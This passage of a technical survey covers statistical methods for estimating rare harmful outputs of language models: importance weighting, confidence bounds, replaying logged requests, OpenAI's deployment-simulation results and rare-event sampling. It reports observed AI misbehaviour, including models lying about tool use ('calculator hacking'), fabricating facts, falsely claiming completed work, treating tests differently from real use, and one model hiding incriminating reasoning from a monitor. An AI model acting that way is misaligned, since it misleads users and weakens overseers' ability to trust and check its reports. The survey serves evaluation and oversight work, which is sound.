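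The bound is unsuitable for rare harms. It requires each request to have exactly one successful response, a condition Kuzborskij and colleagues added after finding an error in their proof. A classification task meets this condition, but a request can have many harmful responses or none. The bound's last term is also too large. At 95% confidence, it is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 records, and reducing it to 60 per million would take about 510 million records.

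### Checking the log more than once

A developer whose result is inconclusive may collect more records and recalculate the interval. Ordinary intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so stopping when the result looks good makes errors more frequent. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, *all* contain the true rate, however often the developer checks.

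*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs them from imaginary bets, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the method. To test whether the new model's harmful-output rate is *v*, the analyst starts with one unit of money and multiplies it, at each record, by

1 + λᵢ · (wᵢ · (1 − *g*ᵢ) − (1 − *v*)),

where λᵢ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the record and small enough that the money can't run out. If *v* is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore rule out any *v* for which it does. The upper limit is the highest rate that remains.

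The method needs no maximum weight, and good predictions of the outcomes can narrow the interval. These are typical upper limits for the running example when 10,000 rated records contain no harmful compliance:

| Method | Upper limit per million | Needs a maximum weight | Valid for small logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 0 | No | No |
| Weighted rule of three | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2,580 | Yes | Yes |
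| Empirical Bernstein, mirrored | 2,300 | No | Yes |
| Confidence sequence, with the best fixed bet | 1,300 | No | Yes |

### Errors that the formulas omit

**Repeated users.** Most of these formulas treat records as independent, but one user can send the same dangerous request many times. If the 20 harmful outputs in the million-record log came from four users with five each, the relative standard deviation would be about 50% instead of 22%. In the worst case, each user receives harmful outputs either every time or never. If 500 users each contributed 20 rated conversations, they would then count as only 500 independent observations in the rule of three, and the new model's limit would rise from 900 to 18,000 per million. Analysts often recalculate the interval by resampling whole users, but if no user received a harmful output, every resample gives an estimate of zero.

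The confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow requests to depend on earlier requests but not on the model's earlier responses. A user who rewords a request after a refusal breaks this condition.

The formulas also treat the weights as exact, even when the propensities behind them are estimated. The mirrored bounds are particularly sensitive to errors in the weights because they depend on how close the harmless records' average weight is to 1. An error that raised every weight by 0.1% would lower the upper limit by about 1,000 per million. Using a judge's scores adds further uncertainty. In the benchmark by Landesberg and Narayan, ordinary 95% intervals around uncalibrated judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Refitting the calibration in each resample and correcting for bias produced intervals that contained it about 95% of the time. When only 5% of answers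 had reference scores, uncertainty in the calibration accounted for about 90% of the total variance.

**Changes in requests.** If dangerous requests rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic after release, the new model's harmful-output rate doubles to 120 per million, and no interval calculated from the old log allows for this. Waudby-Smith and colleagues address changes within a log. In their simulation, the true value changed abruptly after 1,000 records, and intervals that assumed a constant value stopped containing it. A confidence sequence for the running average remained valid, but that average describes past traffic. A developer can estimate a separate rate for each type of request and weight the rates by each type's latest share of traffic, as long as the rates within each type stay the same.

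If a developer compares *N* models on one log and reports only the best, the chance of an error grows with *N*. Replacing *x* with *x* + ln *N* in the bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues makes it valid for all the candidates at once. In the weighted rule of three, ln(20*N*) replaces the 3. With 100 candidates and a weight of 3 for each, the limit rises from 900 to 2,280 per million. *N* has to include candidates the developer has already discarded.

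Alternatively, the developer can choose a model using half the log and calculate its bound from the other half, which gives a limit of 1,800 per million if that half contains no harmful output. Splitting the log gives the lower of the two limits when there are more than 20 candidates. But propensity overfitting can still occur when the developer uses the first half to choose a model.

A reliable bound can still help with common outcomes. When Kuzborskij and colleagues chose among three policies on eight real datasets, choosing by their bound gave average rewards of 0.90 to 0.91 on every dataset, while using the raw doubly robust estimate gave 0.21 to 0.91. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) analyses several policies jointly, because estimates from the same log are correlated.

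### Diagnostic checks

The mean weight should be close to 1, both overall and within any group of requests, such as those about one topic. In the running example, the standard deviation of this mean over 10,000 records is 0.0005, so a mean of 0.99 would indicate a serious error in the propensities or a lack of support. At 3 nats the standard deviation is 0.2, and a mean of 0.99 would be unremarkable. The check doesn't work on records grouped by response, because the models are supposed to give different responses. A mean of 1 also doesn't show that the weights on the few harmful outputs are correct.

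A low effective sample size (ESS) in a risk category means that a few records dominate that category's estimate, but a high ESS is of little use without the number of harmful outputs.

The *tail index* describes how quickly large weights become rare. If the chance of a weight above *t* falls like *t*^(−*a*), then *a* is the index, and the variance is finite only if *a* exceeds 2. An analyst can estimate it from the *k* largest weights:

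*a* ≈ *k* / Σ ln(wᵢ / *u*),

where *u* is the next largest weight. At 3 nats, the largest 1% of weights give an index of about 1.2. The true variance is finite in that case, but the low index correctly warns that a log of this size can't be used to estimate it. A high index is less informative, because it describes only the weights that appeared.

Landesberg and Narayan also compare the distributions of judge scores for the two models' answers. They calculate an affinity, which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap, and require at least 0.85 before relying on weights. The affinity can detect a broad change in quality, but 40 extra harmful answers per million would barely affect it.

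In an *identical-model check*, the developer runs the whole calculation with the old model as its own target. Every weight should be 1, and the estimate should equal the plain average. Landesberg and Narayan's identical models failed this check, with an ESS of 26% instead of 100%. The check can find errors in stored probabilities, tokenisation and settings, but not errors that affect only the new model's probabilities. It also can't show whether the two models are similar enough for weighting to work.

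### When to report a bound or no number

A developer should report no number if the identical-model check fails, or if the mean weight differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. They should also report none if harmful outputs may have no support, if the judge fails its audit on the new model's answers and they can't recalibrate it, or if users chose which conversations to rate and they can't limit the resulting bias.

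If the checks pass but the log contains few or no harmful outputs, the developer should report an upper bound instead of an estimate. Calculating the bound requires either a justified maximum weight or a method that works without one. An estimate with an interval becomes reasonable once the log contains about 25 harmful outputs from different users, with similar weights, because its relative standard deviation is then about 20%.

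A report on the running example might read: "No harmful compliances appeared in 10,000 randomly rated conversations from separate users. If no harmful output has a weight above 3, the new model's harmful-output rate is below 900 per million with 95% confidence." If the developer's limit is 50 per million, this result doesn't support release. Lowering the bound to 50 per million would take 180,000 such conversations with no harmful compliances.

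## Why not run the new model on the old requests?

Weighting is difficult because the log contains only the old model's answers. A developer that can run the new model can avoid weights by using replay. The developer gives the new model the logged requests, labels its fresh answers for refusal or harm and takes a plain average:

Replay = (1/*n*) · Σ *g*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ′),

where *y*ᵢ′ is the new model's answer to request *x*ᵢ. Replay needs no propensities. Long answers add no variance, and it doesn't matter whether the old model could have written them. Replay also needs no ratings, so in the running example the developer can use all one million requests instead of the 10,000 rated ones.

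With error-free labels, running the new model on the million old requests gives an average estimate of 60 harmful outputs per million, with a standard deviation of 8. The estimate from weighting a million labelled old answers has a standard deviation of 13. If the two models' wording of harmful answers differs by 3 nats, the standard deviation rises to about 270 for weighting but stays at 8 for running the new model.

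The new model can also answer each request more than once. With ten answers per request, the standard deviation falls to about 3 per million. More answers can't reduce it below about 2 per million, because the number of dangerous requests users send also varies by chance. Extra answers also don't remove errors in the labels, including a judge's false alarms.

### OpenAI's test of replay

Williams and colleagues tested replay, which they call deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They picked random user messages from ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each one and had the next model in the series respond. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as lying about tools. After each model's release, the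 same graders labelled its real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before release. It revised them after the release, on 20 April 2026, using a more realistic replay, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

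OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of hard prompts, selected from real traffic because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of one type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast, and replay was right in all four. Three of the hard prompts' six failures were ties on extremism, because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts. Without those three cases, replay was right in nine out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

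Replay also predicts the rates themselves. Across the three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
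| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the behaviour became three times as common. The extremism forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5. In a log of about 200,000 conversations, a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 means two or three answers, so chance could explain much of that error. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

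Replay forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour no better overall than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way favours replay, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. The grouping is also of limited use to a developer, who learns only after release which categories changed.

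The p-values changed as the team revised its inputs. The comparison with GPT-5.2's rates gave p = 0.64 with the March forecasts, 0.20 with the April ones, and 0.66 after final corrections, one of which fixed a copying error that had favoured replay. The comparison with the hard prompts gave 0.13, 0.006 and 0.047 at the same three stages. The team does not treat the 0.047 as confirmation, because it made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes.

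Replayed answers can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of replayed answers would have detected it before release. This finding is weak evidence about how sensitive such audits are, because it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

An audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team limited this claim to behaviours more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. It assumed that the audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A new harm at the new model's rate in the running example (6 per 100,000) would exceed the threshold, but one at the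 old model's rate (2 per 100,000) would not.

Replay is also harder for models to recognise as a test than ordinary benchmarks are, which matters because models may treat tests differently from real use. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It classified at least 98.9% of every group of ordinary benchmarks as tests.

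### Errors from the replay and errors from changed requests

A replay can fail because it runs the model under conditions that differ from real use, or because users of the new model send different requests. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on requests that users had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

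forecast / real rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's requests / replay on GPT-5.4's requests) × (replay on GPT-5.4's requests / real rate).

The ratio of the rates in the two replays measures the effect of changed requests. The ratio of the second replay's rate to the real rate measures errors in the replay environment, since both rates come from the same model and the same source of requests.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Errors from the environment can also cancel errors from the old requests, so a forecast can be right by accident if the environment halves the measured rate of harm and the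 old requests double it.

A developer can test the environment before release by replaying the old model and comparing the result with its known rate in use. For harassment, replay put GPT-5.2 at 37.6 per 100,000, but its rate in use was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio would have changed it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. But for sexual content, the same method would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the actual 110. The test can show that the old model's replay is biased, but the new model's replay may not have the same bias.

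OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, includes pre-release replay estimates and warns of "significant biases" in some of them. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused facts to be wrongly flagged as fabricated. The disallowed-content estimates also exclude the filters around the model, so OpenAI expected lower rates of this content in production.

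Requests change even while the same model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system's standing instructions may explain part of this. They sampled GPT-5.2's requests from a period of about seven weeks ending on 31 January 2026, and later concluded that the most recent requests might have given better forecasts.

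The log also omitted much of OpenAI's traffic. It came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. People seeking dangerous help may well prefer a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing. Suppose half the traffic is excluded and dangerous requests are twice as common in that half. The new model in the running example would then produce 90 harmful outputs per million overall, but replay would still estimate 60.

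### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators can often use a new model through an API, but they rarely have access to a developer's logs. They can replay public conversations instead. The main candidate is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last message in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The misbehaviour rates estimated from these answers differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models misbehaved more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

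*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but an error that large could easily hide a threefold rise like the one in the running example. The sample size also limits which behaviours can be detected. By the rule of three again, a behaviour has to occur about three times in 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at all.

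WildChat elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the earlier turns. For six categories related to work with tools, such as fabricated facts and false claims of completed work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme cases presumably account for that figure, because the average error over all eight misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

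A model's hidden reasoning helps a judge to recognise deception, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty became about three times as large.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to identify any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Petri looks for severe misbehaviour, whereas WildChat mostly contains everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether the agreement means that ordinary failures predict severe ones or that ordinary failures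 account for much of Petri's score. They also note that GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, its developer.

### Conversations that the old model shaped

Replay makes only the last response new. The old model wrote the earlier ones, and users chose their next messages in reply to them.

Suppose that 1,000 conversations open with a borderline question. The old model answers 10% of these questions, and every user who gets an answer then asks for something dangerous, so the log contains 100 dangerous follow-ups. If the new model complies with 20% of them, replaying the log produces 20 harmful outputs. But if the new model would have answered 30% of the opening questions, in real use it would receive 300 dangerous follow-ups and produce 60 harmful outputs, three times the replay estimate.

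Importance weights can correct for this. The weight for a conversation is the product of the ratios for all the earlier responses:

W = Π π(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / π₀(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ),

where *h*ₜ is the conversation up to response *y*ₜ. The users' own messages don't appear, because a user who has seen the same text is assumed to reply in the same way whichever model wrote it. In the example, each follow-up gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and the 20 harmful outputs become 60.

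With real text, this correction brings back the extreme weights that replay avoided. If the models differ by 3 nats per response, 10,000 conversations with one earlier response have an effective sample size of about 25. With two earlier responses, it is below 1 under the normal approximation. With five, the divergence is 15 nats, and the Chatterjee and Diaconis threshold is about three million conversations. A developer therefore has to choose between accepting a small bias whose exact size is unknown and applying a correction that has enormous variance.

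For the GPT-5 series, the bias from old conversation histories seems to have been modest. When Williams and colleagues switched from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's, both the users' requests and the earlier responses changed, but no category's rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, these models are closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the bias would stay modest after a large change in capabilities.

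A language model can also play the user, so that the conversation develops in response to the new model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 this way on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, checking every response instead of only the last. Its simulated users were adversarial, which helps to find failures that emerge over long conversations but doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, a developer would need simulated users that behave like real ones, and would have to check them against real conversations.

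Simulations based on old conversations cannot cover entirely new uses. If people bring more dangerous requests to a more capable model, both replay and weighting will underestimate the harm.

### Agents and their tools

Replay is harder for *agents*, models that carry out tasks by using tools. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and sends network requests, so its next step depends on systems that may have changed since the log was made. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

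Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, each with a saved copy of the code as it stood at the time. The imitating model could run commands in that copy and consult a database of past tool results, the original record and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated continuations of the same task and tried to pick out the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had all these aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when it had none.

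Even if a simulation looks real, an agent might misbehave more or less often in it than in real use. Replaying the old agent tests this more directly. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. According to GPT-5.5's system card, replays with that model suggested that it was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was of low severity, and both models had a rate of 0.01% at the monitor's second-highest severity level.

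OpenAI still uses such simulations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depend on that reasoning, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour that went unflagged.

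A developer without working copies of the tools can try to learn a simulator from the log. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* proposes one, called ADWM. The new agent reads a simulated observation, such as a web page, and chooses an action. The simulator then generates the next observation and predicts the reward. These steps repeat until the simulator predicts that the task has ended. The estimate is the average total reward over many runs.

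The simulator generates a compact numerical version of the whole observation at once, rather than writing it token by token, where an early mistake affects everything after it. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, a technique called *diffusion*. At each step, the new agent's probabilities steer the result towards observations after which that agent would probably continue in ways found in the log.

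The tests covered question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. Most compared five versions of one agent, in which random actions replaced between none and all of its choices. Old and new agents differed so much that the logarithm of a whole-task weight reached between 18 and 35 nats. These are the average rank correlations between estimated and real performance in six comparisons:

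| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| SNIPS | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| DR | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| IPS | −0.61 | −0.90 |

IPS usually ranked the agents in nearly the wrong order. Some of SNIPS's positive correlations arose only because computer rounding turned tiny weights into ties.

These results are preliminary. With only five versions to rank, the 95% interval for one of ADWM's correlations ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking agents by how randomly they act is also probably easier than choosing between two serious candidates for release. The rewards measured task success, and a method can rank agents well without estimating their rates accurately, so the results don't establish that ADWM can estimate how often an agent causes harm.

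The steering is also questionable for that purpose. In a real environment, the next observation depends on what has happened so far, including the agent's last action, not on what the agent is likely to do next. Steering improved the rankings, but it could distort absolute rates by giving the agent observations that suit it unusually well.

### When the logged responses are still needed

Replaying old requests through the new model can't show how users would react to its answers. If the outcome being measured is a user reaction, the developer still has to rely on logged reactions to the old model, with all the problems of selective ratings.

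Weighting is also useful if the developer can calculate the new model's probabilities but can't safely let it act. For example, the developer can calculate how likely an agent is to delete a file in a recorded situation without letting it delete anything. If the developer has no access to the new model, weighting doesn't work either, because it needs those probabilities.

Outside auditors who hold only records cannot run the new model. They can label the old model's answers and estimate its rates of refusals and harmful outputs directly. To estimate the new model's rates, they need the probability that each model gives to each recorded response. Usually only the developer can supply these probabilities, and an auditor can check them only partly, for example by testing whether the ratio of new to old probability averages close to 1. If the auditor can query the new model, even without seeing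 its probabilities, replaying the recorded requests is a better test of refusals and harmful outputs.

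## How can data be collected so that rare harms can be measured?

Replay gives the developer new answers only to the requests users happened to send. In the running example, 999 of every 1,000 requests are ordinary, so nearly all the answers the developer generates and labels are ones that can't be harmful. The developer can instead sample mostly from requests where harm is likely.

The estimator is still IPS. Each weight is *p* / *q*, where *p* is the probability that a given request and response occur when people use the new model, and *q* is the probability that the developer's procedure selects them. The developer sets *q* in a designed sample, whereas in an existing log it depends on the old model and its users. The ideal *q* is proportional to *p* · *g*, which makes every sample harmful and every weight equal to the harmful-output rate, so a single sample would give the exact answer.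 Constructing this distribution requires already knowing the rate, but a rough approximation can still help a great deal. Suppose a procedure produces harmful outputs half the time, in the same proportions as the new model. Each harmful output then has a weight of 0.00006 / 0.5, or 120 per million. With 100 samples, the estimate averages 60 per million with a standard deviation of 6 per million, which is more precise than the estimate from labelling a million ordinary answers from the new model.

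### Designing the log

The developer has to plan how to collect user reactions before the conversations take place, because only users can supply them. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, assume that a system records each propensity as it responds. They also assume that the operator keeps every old policy, so that the probability of any response under that policy can be calculated later. For a language model, this means keeping retired models in working order.

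The developer can also let several approved models each serve a share of the traffic. Many companies already have logs from multiple models because they run several A/B tests in parallel, as He, Xia and colleagues (2019) note in *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*. The developer should assign users to the models at random and over the same period. Pooled estimates assume that every model received the same mix of requests, which is false if one model served weekdays and another weekends, or if users chose their own model.

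The simplest way to pool the records is to divide the new model's probability by that of whichever model wrote the response. *Balanced weights* divide it by the average probability across all the logging models:

w(*x*, *y*) = π(*y* | *x*) / Σ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) · πᵢ(*y* | *x*),

where model *i* supplied *n*ᵢ of the *n* records. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if every logging model has support, balanced weights never have a higher variance than the simple ones. They also need less support, because it is enough that at least one logging model could have given each response.

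Suppose the main model served 90% of a million requests and a second approved model served the rest. The main model complied with one dangerous request in 10,000 and the second with 2% of dangerous requests, while the new model complies with 6%. Reviewers label every answer. With simple weights, a harmful answer has a weight of 600 if it came from the main model and 3 if it came from the second, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 180 per million. With balanced weights, every harmful answer has a weight of 29, and the standard deviation falls to about 42 per million.

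Simple pooling can be so inefficient that discarding data improves the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with one record from each of two policies, only one of which resembles the target:

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Simple weights, both records | 64.27 |
| Balanced weights, both records | 12.43 |
| Only the record from the similar policy | 4.27 |
| A separate estimate from each log, weighted by precision | 4.19 |

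The last method gives each log a weight inversely proportional to the variance of its weighted outcomes. In experiments on classification data, it did better than balanced weights when the logging policies differed greatly, but worse when they were similar. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, later derived an estimator with the lowest possible variance in every case, provided its predictions of the outcomes become accurate as the data grow.

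Precision weighting is risky for rare harms because the developer has to estimate each log's variance from its records. If a log contains no harmful outputs, its estimated variance is zero, so the formula gives that log unlimited weight and the pooled estimate is zero. Balanced weights avoid this problem because they depend only on the models' probabilities.

Balanced weights also have an upper limit if the new model served some of the traffic. If its share was α, the average probability in the denominator is at least α · π(*y* | *x*), so no weight can exceed 1/α. A 1% share limits every weight to 100, however long the response. Several of the confidence bounds require such a limit, but this method provides it only for a model that the developer has already judged safe enough to serve users.

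### The ethical limit on random responses

Agarwal and colleagues point out that an operator can guarantee support by giving every possible output a minimum probability above zero. On a news site, this means readers see a few poorly chosen articles, but with dangerous requests it would mean giving harmful help on purpose. If the main model above had to comply with dangerous requests at least 1% of the time, its harmful outputs would rise from 0.1 to 10 per million. Developers should not randomly give users harmful answers to improve an estimate, especially since the people harmed may never have used the system.

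A developer can still randomise among acceptable responses. It might vary the wording of refusals, or choose at random whether to answer a borderline question when either response would be reasonable. The results would show how users react to refusals, without confounding from differences in the requests that trigger them. The developer can study harmful answers by generating them offline, without showing them to users.

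### Labelling in strata

Labelling old conversations doesn't change what users received, so the developer can choose freely which ones to label. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar problem in evaluating search engines, where a sampling rule determines which query-document pairs go to human judges. As with the correction for missing ratings, each label needs a weight of one over the probability of selecting that conversation, but here the developer knows the probability exactly.

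Suppose the developer wants to measure the old model's harmful-output rate of 20 per million, and reviewers make no errors. A random sample of 10,000 records gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 45 per million. Now suppose a classifier flags 90% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones. The developer labels every flagged record and a random 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
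|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,899 | 998,101 |
| Records labelled | 1,899 | 9,981 |
| Harmful outputs among all records | 18 | 2 |
| Harmful outputs among labelled records | 18 | 0.02 |
| Weight of each label | 1 | 100 |
| Contribution to the variance | 18 | 200 |

Each contribution is the expected number of labelled harmful outputs times the squared weight. The total is 218, so the standard deviation is about 15 per million. Reviewers must label 11,880 records, slightly more than before, but a random sample would need about 92,000 labels to be as precise.

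The classifier's misses account for 92% of the remaining variance. In 98% of logs, the 1% sample contains none of the harmful outputs that the classifier missed, and the estimate averages 18 per million. In the other 2%, the sample contains at least one, which raises the estimate by at least 100 per million. If the classifier caught 99% of dangerous requests, the standard deviation would fall to about 6 per million. The developer could get the same precision with the original classifier by labelling 10% of the unflagged records, but that would take about 90,000 more labels.

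For a fixed number of labels, the best labelling probability for each group is proportional to the square root of its harmful-output rate. In the example, the rate for flagged records is about 4,700 times the rate for the others, so the developer should label flagged records about 69 times as often. Changing the example's ratio from 100 to 1 to 69 to 1 would barely affect the precision.

If the classifier gives a score, the developer can add a middle group. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests account for 1.8 of the 2 missed harmful outputs. Labelling 10% of this group and 1% of the rest adds only 1,800 labels and halves the standard deviation to about 7.5.

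These standard deviations assume the developer knows how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. If the developer has no other evidence and finds nothing harmful among the 9,981 unflagged records it labels, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 300 harmful outputs per million unflagged records. To rule out a rate that high, the developer could test the classifier on dangerous requests that reviewers found by other means, or label many more unflagged records.

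The developer can reuse the labels for the new model by multiplying each label's weight by the importance weight of 3. The estimate of 60 per million then has a standard deviation of 44, compared with 134 for 10,000 random labels. Replaying all the requests and labelling the new model's answers under the same rules reduces the standard deviation further, to 26. The classifier reads only the request, so it flags the same records.

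### Sampling rare answers offline

Stratified labelling can only find harmful answers that a model has already given. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, a single answer to that request will almost always be safe.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much a single answer can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training, and a judge model decided which answers were harmful:

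| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single answer came from choosing the likeliest token at each step, and the 10,000 came from ordinary random sampling.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues sampled from a model they had made more likely to produce the outputs in question. They then applied IPS, with this sampling model in place of the old model. With 1,000 samples per request, most of the estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, they report that the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000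 from 500 samples.

They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. The sampling model helped most where these failures were rarest.

The evidence is weaker for very rare answers. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary answers include one on average, but there is a 37% chance that they include none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests from the comparison if the ordinary sample contained no harmful answer. They also report some much smaller estimates, including one of five in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm. Both sets of estimates used the same judge, so comparing them can't reveal the judge's errors. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only single requests to models without hidden reasoning.

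### What a sampling model can miss

A sampling model can make harm common and still miss most of the ways the original model causes it. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and another with probability 0.0009, for a total of 1 in 1,000. The sampling model gives the first kind with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.000001. A run of 1,000 samples will contain about 500 harmful answers, nearly always all of the first kind and all with the same weight. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size among these answers is as high as it can be, but the estimate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the effective sample size can stay high in this situation.

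Yang and colleagues tested their sampling method on events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a short text. Adding up the token's probability at each position until it appears gives an unbiased estimate of its chance of appearing, even from a text that doesn't contain it. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, taking into account the preparation of the sampling model.

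The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in ten million, on average 95% of estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates could be checked against precise reference values because next-token probabilities directly give the chance of a particular token. Most safety labels have no equally precise check, because those probabilities don't give the chance that a judge will call an answer harmful.

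*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the original model to generate many answers in parallel, without a separate sampling model. The method pauses at intervals to copy some unfinished answers and drop others. If it replaces an answer that has a weight of 1/1,000 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is unbiased whichever answers the method copies, but a poor choice makes it less precise.

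They compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples in each of five runs. The last column gives the expected error of ordinary sampling with the same total number of samples, calculated from the relative standard deviation:

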